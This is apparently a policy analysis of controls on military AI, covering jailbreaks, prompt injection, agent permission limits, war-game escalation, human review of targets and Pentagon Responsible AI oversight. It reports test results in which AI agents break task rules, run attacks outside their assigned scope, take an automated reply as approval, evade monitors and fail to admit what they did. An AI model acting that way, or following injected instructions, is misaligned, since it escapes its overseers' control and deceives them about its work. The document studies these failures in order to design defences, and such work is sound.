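*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop investigators at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, from developing detailed attack plans.

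Newer models do not always resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting them and compensated by adjusting what the model refuses, according to thezvi. Further training by a customer can do more damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's refusal training. The Department would not deliberately train a model on such examples, but it has asked for models that rarely refuse. Retraining a model to refuse less could also weaken refusals that the Department wants to keep, so testers would have to measure again how often the model refuses requests it should accept and accepts requests it should refuse.

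The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, favours several layers of safeguards because each layer has weaknesses. Most published results cover only one layer. For example, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers it uses in its products. This is a fair way to find weaknesses in the model, but a customer needs to know how often the model and classifiers fail together, because a request that gets past the model may also get past the classifiers.

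The users of a secret network are cleared officials, so a hostile outsider with a jailbreak is less likely there than a hurried officer who mistakes an unlawful request for a lawful one. Jailbreak tests do not cover that officer's plainly worded request. It therefore makes sense to vary a model's limits by user and task, as OpenAI has begun to do with cyber work. The company trained Astra to refuse more when a user looks high-risk, and planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to a small group it had approved separately. The Department could similarly let a bomb disposal unit ask about detonators and still block the same account from searching for Americans' home addresses. This arrangement depends on secure logins, because anyone who stole an account would gain its permissions.

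### Why text can redirect a model

In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into a document, web page or email, and a language model that reads it follows the instruction instead of treating it as text to analyse. Armed forces are exposed to this because they read a great deal of text written by their enemies. A captured order might include an instruction for any AI summarising it to leave out a certain bridge. An air gap does not prevent this, because an analyst carries the document across it.

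Databases have a similar weakness. If a program pastes a customer's name into a command, an attacker can enter another command instead of a name. Engineers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. They cannot do the same for a language model, because it receives the user's instructions and the captured document as one sequence of text and has learned from examples which parts to follow. Developers can train it on more examples, but not on every wording an attacker might invent. Nobody has found a complete fix that still lets the model read and act on ordinary text.

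Training has nevertheless helped. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find injections that work, then trains its models to resist them. In its own tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. OpenAI used the same approach in training as in these tests, so an outside test is more convincing. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks on agents that were writing code, using software tools or operating a computer. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

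That is a large improvement, but an enemy can make far more than 15 attempts. If attempts are independent and each injection has a 0.21% chance of working, as in OpenAI's own test, the chance that at least one of 1,000 works is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it until someone notices.

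Government testers have found such weaknesses in products already on sale. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hijacked ChatGPT Agent in about half of its attempts, despite several layers of protection. Unlike an enemy, who would have kept the weakness secret, CAISI reported it to OpenAI, which says the work led to security improvements.

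Narrow permissions limit the harm when an injection succeeds:

| What the agent can do | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|
| Read one set of reports and write a summary | A misleading summary |
| Read other files as well | A summary containing information that its readers should not see |
| Send messages or open web pages | Secrets sent to the attacker |
| Change a target list | A false target added, or a real one removed |

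An agent that writes summaries does not need permission to send messages or change a target list. Software outside the model can withhold both permissions, and nothing written in a document the agent reads will grant them. Testers can check this control by having the agent attempt each forbidden action and confirming that the software stops it.

Some tasks involve both reading untrusted text and using a risky permission. Engineers can split such a task between two models. For example, one model reads captured documents and can only fill in a fixed form with a date, a grid reference and a vehicle type chosen from a list. The other model can update a database but receives only the form. An instruction hidden in a document cannot pass through a field that accepts only a grid reference. It could still cause the first model to enter the wrong grid reference, so someone would have to check the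 location against another source, such as a satellite image.

This design makes the system less flexible. A two-model arrangement can pass on a warning that a prisoner's account contradicts the document only if engineers included a field for it. Commanders want agents partly because agents can handle work that nobody planned in detail, but the permissions this requires also give an attacker more to exploit.

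### Do agents stay within their task?

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026 AISI published results for five frontier models on cyber tests with clear rules. All five broke the rules in some runs without being told to, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI also reports that the models did not reliably admit this when asked, so a supervisor cannot depend on an agent's own account of what it did.

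AISI followed this in September with a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra could attack software outside the scope of its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

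These rates come from simulated attacks that touched no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block this activity. AISI says the main limitation is simulation awareness, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could have raised the rates if Astra treated the exercise as a game, or lowered them if it recognised a test. After reading the records of the runs, AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

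Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is useful only if a person answers or the software treats silence as a refusal. A military agent that works overnight will often have no one to ask, so engineers should write the code that carries out its actions to stop when no one answers.

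OpenAI's own tests, also without its wider safeguards, rank the two newer models the other way round:

| Who ran the test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Retrying or bypassing after an automatic reviewer blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Looking for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Attacking a planted shortcut during a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
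| AISI | Completing an attack on software outside the assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's rates count completed attacks and a more capable model will complete more of those it starts. But AISI also found that Astra took several kinds of unsanctioned action at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI penalises cheating in training and says that it did not train Astra on planted shortcuts specifically. Six days after the release, it added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI's results support this caution, because Astra did much worse than Sol in the AISI simulation despite doing better in OpenAI's figures.

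AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, Astra should have reached military users by 3 October, so a buyer who relied on published evidence would have had five days to respond. The US government may have learned of the result earlier, because AISI had tested the model before its release.

OpenAI also gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of tasks, compared with 18.8% for Sol. OpenAI then added a written policy telling the models when to stop and ask the user. This cut Sol's rate to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%. The policy cannot prevent a leak that the model does not identify as a leak, and Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

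The tasks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should go wrong less often. Even at a hundredth of Astra's 3.0% rate, 100,000 agents doing ten tasks a day each would produce about 300 unintended outcomes daily. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil are probably too simple to do much harm, but those that can send messages, delete files or change records need limits enforced outside the model.

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The review was a real control because it stopped a release, at a commercial cost. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November is less reassuring. According to its system card, the model is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests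 of this kind and worse at reporting obstacles. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results harder to trust.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

During tests in 2026, AI agents at several laboratories reached real outside systems, as Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) and other outlets reported. The laboratories responded mostly by adding controls around the models.

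OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and encrypted its stored copies of Astra. It now monitors everything Astra-based models do with software tools inside the company. The monitor alerts staff, who can stop the work. A new model must pass tests of its behaviour before employees may use it, and its use is restricted at first. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules. It has since added similar monitoring of Astra's tool use to its public service.

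Bloomberg reports that the company also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers. After an incident in its own testing, AISI announced security changes on 1 October, said that work remained, and published a study of the failure on 23 October.

Cutting off the internet is the strongest of these measures, because it does not depend on the model's training or on a monitor recognising a problem. Monitoring covers more kinds of misbehaviour but is less certain. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid its monitors when testers told it to try. AISI warns that isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping it.

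The Department's secret networks have no internet connection, so an agent on SIPRNet cannot reach a public website, but it may be able to reach thousands of other military systems on the same network. An agent's access should be limited to the systems its task requires. If its job is to check 40 computers for a security flaw, engineers can put it on a connection that reaches only those 40, with a password that expires when the job ends. A written instruction to leave other computers alone would not enforce this limit, because AISI's simulation showed that a frontier model may not comply with such an instruction.

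OpenAI introduced its new controls after serious failures, and it has not shown how often the controls fail. The Department could still require each vendor of agents to demonstrate, on a copy of the military network, the same kinds of control, including isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the agent. It could also require vendors to report how long a person took to stop an agent that had strayed from its task.

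### Language models in simulated crises

A model can stay within its task, accept every legitimate request and still give dangerous advice. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional countries, all controlled by copies of one model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers repeated the simulation with five models, all now obsolete, and three starting situations, one of them peaceful. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and with several of them the countries built up weapons in response to one another. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of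 GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. No model gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

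The 95% figure is not a forecast of what would happen if a government took a model's advice. A model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, and it may have learned from novels and strategy texts that nuclear crises end in nuclear use. The result also depends on the situation and actions the researchers chose. A game that starts in a severe crisis and lists nuclear strikes among the options will produce more of them than a real government would consider.

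Human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in life, so a comparison with people in the same game is more informative. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave teams drawn from 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. This study also used older models, and it supports a narrower conclusion than Payne's headline number does: planners cannot assume that a model will weigh escalation as experienced officers do.

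None of the other controls on language models addresses this weakness well. A recommendation to strike first may contain no false statement, break no rule on forbidden requests and fall within the task of proposing options. A planning tool's specification could require it to offer at least one option that reduces tension, and software could check that the option is there, but not whether the model had presented it fairly.

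Testers can measure how stable a model's advice is. They could give it the same crisis 200 times, half with a 24-hour deadline and half without, and compare how often it recommends an attack. If the deadline alone raises the rate from 10% to 60%, officers should not use the model to rank options in a crisis, because real crises nearly always have deadlines.

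## Whether human approval works as a control

The Department of Defense, Anthropic and OpenAI all count on people to catch errors that training, classifiers and hard limits miss. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but sets no standard for how good it must be. Testers could assess an approving officer as they would any other component, by measuring how often he or she approves a wrong target or rejects a right one. Nobody appears to have published those rates for officers reviewing real targets. Experiments and past accidents suggest that trained people can resist bad advice but can make serious mistakes when they lack time or their own source of information.

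### What a reviewer's error rate changes

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the wrong targets let 2 through, and reviewers who catch 40% let 6 through. The same software therefore leads to three times as many wrong strikes with the weaker reviewers.

Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If they wrongly reject 5% of the other 990, they discard about 50 good targets. A commander sees rejections and delays the same day but may never learn that an approved target was wrong, so reviewers mostly face pressure to approve.

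### Why people defer to software

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, often starts as a reasonable habit. An analyst who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all correct learns that checking rarely finds errors, and she has other work to do. She starts to look only for errors that stand out, which saves time but means she may miss an error that looks normal.

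*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. An approval screen does little to prevent omissions, because the reviewer can't see from it that something is missing.

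More accurate software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The accurate system may still do less harm overall, since it makes fewer errors for people to miss. But a developer who halves the software's error rate cannot assume that reviewers will still catch the same share of the remaining errors.

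The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice from software and rely on their own judgement. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but make the system useless.

Language models may encourage deference because they write well. Kane and Chaudhry worry about articulate recommendations that come with precise coordinates and a ranking. Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably solve the problem, because some explanations increase misplaced trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that found tools work better when they make users check the output. For example, targeting software could prompt an officer to say what a picture shows before it displays its own label.

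### What experiments have measured

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a preprint of a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked them to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change the answer.

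Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Reliance seems to rise with a little familiarity and fall with a lot. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because switching was often correct.

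Two other results matter for targeting. People who got every practice round right changed their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right, so skill at the task probably helps reviewers resist the advice. People also changed their answer more often when the picture was harder, by about 3 percentage points. If the same pictures are hard for the software, people will rely on its advice more when that advice is worse.

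In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

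Those percentages make both groups look better than they were, because they seem to include trials in which the AI was right. In an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Some cadets had probably chosen the wrong answer before the AI suggested it, so the 8.3% figure does not mean that cadets caught the other 92% of the AI's errors.

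Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. Judging by the number of trials, this count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right, so it probably overstates their distrust.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who responded the same way would rely too much on a system whose vendor exaggerated its testing.

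The result is encouraging for the Department, and its authors call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But an officer reviewing targets faces different conditions:

- The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the software's proposal first.
- About half of the advice was wrong. An officer may see hundreds of correct proposals before a wrong one.
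- The test took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on it.
- It could not measure errors of omission.

The adviser was also a simulated algorithm that labelled an aircraft friendly or enemy. No published experiment seems to have measured how often military reviewers accept a language model's wrong target when it comes with a fluent written argument.

### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons for decades. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

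During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified each aircraft as an enemy missile. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of 11 Patriot launches, and that the Army had introduced new measures to put people firmly in control before the F/A-18 was shot down.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame the way the Army organised the work more than individual carelessness. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and crews had come to trust Patriot after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement, so the approval step failed to prevent the error. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked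 on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The Navy gave Aegis crews a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. According to a 1991 training manual, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, so crews should send aircraft to look at a contact that did not respond. But if time was short, they were to assume that the contact was an enemy, which removed their main protection against a faulty sensor.

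In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this information and reported a descending military aircraft.

These cases show that "a human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. To estimate how many errors the human will catch, a buyer needs to know what mode the system starts in, how many people check it and what they have practised. The cases cannot show which service's approach is safer, because there were few accidents, the missions differed, and nobody has published a count of the errors that crews caught.

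### What makes a review meaningful

Four conditions decide whether a reviewer has a real chance of catching an error, and exercises can test each of them:

| Condition | What undermines it | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them | The share of planted errors that officers catch at different speeds |
| Independent information | The officer sees only the record that the software used | The share caught when that record is wrong but a new picture is right |
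| Training | Officers have seen the system work but never seen it fail | Whether they can say in advance where it is likely to fail |
| Authority to say no | Rejections count against the officer or the unit | How often superiors overrule a rejection, and whether they were right |

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. This is mostly true of independent information, because designers choose what appears on the screen. It is less true of time and authority, because on the day of an operation a commander can add reviewers, slow the pace or back an officer's refusal.

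Training also has to preserve skills that the software makes less necessary. After the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, investigators and analysts worried that automation had left pilots less able to fly without it. Officers who only approve target lists may likewise lose the ability to compile them, and so become worse at recognising bad entries.

The software's default affects the officer's authority over targets. If a target goes forward unless someone objects, an officer too busy to review it has in effect approved it. Requiring the officer's approval first means that a busy officer causes a delay instead.

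### Time per target in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran put human review under far more pressure than any experiment has. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to help produce the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 Iraq war, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data. They also cite a book on Project Maven which says the programme has since made 5,000 targets a day possible.

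Simple division shows how much time those rates would leave if reviewers worked around the clock and each target went through one queue:

| Pace | One queue | Ten queues in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes over 38 days (about 342 a day) | About 4 minutes | About 42 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in a day | 86 seconds | About 14 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds | About 3 minutes |

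The table shows how much work a promise of careful review would require, not how long officers spent. The Department has not published the time spent or the number of reviewers, and officers may have examined many targets well before the war. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. For 5,000 targets, more than 300 people would be needed.

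In remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day, each target got about five minutes. Sankar was promoting his product, and planning is not the same as review, but a smaller planning team leaves fewer people who know a target well enough to question it.

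Claude's role could also make a review less independent. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) says that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. An officer or lawyer who reads only that draft is relying on Claude's own argument to judge its proposal.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, says that AI helps his staff process information quickly and that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. He does not say how long they have to decide or what they look at. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports former officials' view that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".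 If commanders measure success by the number of strikes, an officer who stops to question a target makes the operation look less successful.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Department began a full investigation in March. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, and it does not appear to have been published by early December.

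The fullest account so far comes from anonymous officials involved in the investigation, in Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of failures:

1. The military's main intelligence database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017.
2. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.
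3. Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
4. The order for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven condensed much of the work of preparing target lists from hours into minutes.
5. Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why.
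6. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one.

On this account, over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The officials' published remarks also do not say what, if anything, Claude contributed.

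If the officials are right, the staff who expected a warning treated its absence as evidence that the record was sound. This is an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test. The case also shows why adding reviewers may not help. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part in approving a target, but if they all work from the same outdated entry, they will tend to make the same mistake. The school operated openly, so a recent satellite image or a web search would have given them independent information.

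Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but say users often have a different idea of what such a tool does. Training should have corrected that idea before the war.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. This is a useful control, but without a published miss rate it could give officers another reason to treat a target with no flags as approved.

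*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives an earlier account, in which former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists over many years and missed the changes in the satellite images. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The two accounts are largely compatible. People made the error and others expected software to find it, but the software that might have done so may never have been run.

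In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Department whether a human had verified the target. UN investigators concluded in September that US forces had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that another strike the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, was too. The Department declined to comment on the UN report.

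### Whether people do better without AI

The best argument for keeping AI in targeting is that people make terrible mistakes without it. The crew of the Vincennes would not have shot down the airliner if they had believed their computer. In August 2021, long before Maven became central to US operations, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Software that compares thousands of old records with new images could plausibly have prevented the Minab strike, and no team of analysts could check every site as often.

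So far, public evidence cannot show whether AI has reduced such errors. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven was introduced. He found that civilian harm rose, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against claims that Maven has already made war safer for civilians, but it does not establish that Maven caused the increase. Changes in the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the recording of deaths could have the same effect.

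Military Times says that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time. That figure for the software alone doesn't settle the matter either, because analysts might do worse on the same pictures, or much better. A decision to field the system should depend on how officers perform with it compared with how they perform without it.

The Department could run an experiment to test whether human approval works as a control. It would assemble several thousand past or simulated targets, including some with outdated records, after investigators had independently established what each one was. It would randomly assign officers to judge them with or without the software, at the pace of a real operation, and record wrong approvals, wrong rejections and the time taken. Wrong targets would have to be rare, as they should be in real use, because officers who expect an error every few minutes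 will check more carefully than they would in war.

Testing whether AI reduces wrongful approvals would take a manageable amount of work. If officers without AI wrongly approved 6 targets in 1,000 and officers with it wrongly approved 2, a test would need about 4,000 targets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per target, both groups together would take about 1,300 hours, or a week for 33 officers. The real total would be somewhat higher, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other and the test would need a wide range of officers as well as targets.

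## Whether armed forces turn AI principles into tested requirements

Experiments on human approval, and most of the other tests that military AI needs, require orders, staff and money. The US Department of Defense has had written AI principles since 2020. By 2026 it had turned them into requirements on some projects but not others, and had cut the staff of the office that oversees its weapons tests by about half.

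### Five principles and six tenets

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI. Terms such as "equitable" and "governable" are too vague to test directly, but an engineer can write a measurable requirement for each principle. The requirements in this table are illustrations and do not come from the Department of Defense.

| Principle | What it asks for | A requirement that someone could test |
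|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and answer for the results | Officers catch at least 95 of every 100 wrong targets that testers plant |
| Equitable | Developers take steps to reduce unintended bias | The error rate in any one region is at most 1.2 times the average |
| Traceable | Staff understand the system and can audit its data and methods | An auditor can find the source of any statement in a summary within ten minutes |
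| Reliable | The system has defined uses and passes tests within them | At most 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, at a stated range and in stated weather |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | The system stops within two seconds of the command, with at most 1 failure in 1,000 attempts |

Checking such a requirement takes much longer than writing it. For the last one, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and someone would have to decide whether to jam the radio link in some of them.

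In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, issued a memo with six tenets for what the Department calls Responsible AI:

- Governance: each part of the Department has people and procedures to oversee its AI.
- Warfighter trust: troops get training, and systems get testing and real-time monitoring.
- Product and acquisition life cycle: teams manage risk from purchase to retirement.
- Requirements validation: officials write Responsible AI into the list of things a system must do.
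- Ecosystem: the Department works with allies, universities and industry.
- Workforce: it recruits and trains people who can do all of this.

Requirements validation is the tenet that could turn the others into tests, but it is not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of Responsible AI for Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described the tenets as "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction, according to KJZZ. Directive 3000.09 binds the developers of autonomous weapons, but it may not apply to a language model that only drafts a target list.

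A plan known as the Pathway followed in 2022. It divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The chief digital and AI office (CDAO) writes the guidance. The armed services and defence agencies, which the Department calls components, carry it out with their own people and resources. Naming someone to lead the work was one of the first tasks they finished.

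### What ten components told GAO

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. It had surveyed ten components about one AI project each. The components were the Pentagon's five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agencies for military intelligence, satellite imagery and defence against weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO's project descriptions were current as of March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

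| What GAO asked about | What the ten reported |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Requirements that match the six tenets | Four said theirs did not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had them or had begun to create them |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

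In the first row, the six teams that identified a risk may be better prepared than the four that found none, because they can act on it. A team that found none may have a harmless project or one at an early stage, as some of the ten were, or it may not have looked for risks. A target recogniser, for example, always carries some risk in operational use.

Accounts differ on what the four said about their requirements. KJZZ reports that the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that a project satisfied five tenets and missed one. EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements matched the tenets. Under either account, a project could have a tested limit on its error rate that nobody had connected to the tenets. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the memo had little influence on those four projects than that the projects lacked tests.

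The three "don't know" answers about monitoring are more worrying. Without monitoring, a team may not notice that a new camera or a change of season has made its recogniser less accurate. Monitoring also affects the design, because engineers have to decide what the system will record, and it requires paying people to read those records. If an official working on a project does not know whether monitoring will happen, the team has probably not planned for it in any detail.

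Two components described practical obstacles to applying the tenets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Marine Corps said that the Department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Much of the work on targets takes place on classified networks. The Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about their proprietary models' data, algorithms or other characteristics. Staff cannot trace a model's errors to its training data if the supplier keeps the data secret, so the Department would have to demand this information in the contract, as it has demanded "any lawful use".

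### How far ten cases can go

GAO warns that the survey does not show how common these gaps are. The Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked ten of them at random and found a problem in four, the share with that problem across the Department could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO calls its sample nongeneralizable, so the survey does not support even that wide a range. Respondents were also describing their own offices' work, which gave them a reason to present it well.

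The officials' answers also predate the opening of GenAI.mil, Hegseth's January strategy and the war with Iran, so they cannot show whether the drive for speed has made testing worse or whether the Department has since fixed the problems the officials described.

### Three staff and a council without a charter

GAO's figures on the central office do not depend on a sample. CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway. This does not mean that the Department has done 55% of the work, because the count treats all the lines as equal. Naming a lead might take an afternoon, while building a good testing tool might take years.

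From 2023, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Three were filled by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Reviewing all 378 uses would leave each of those three people with 126, though the components are supposed to do most of the work themselves. Six of the ten components said that shared resources and good examples would help them apply the tenets, Military Times reports.

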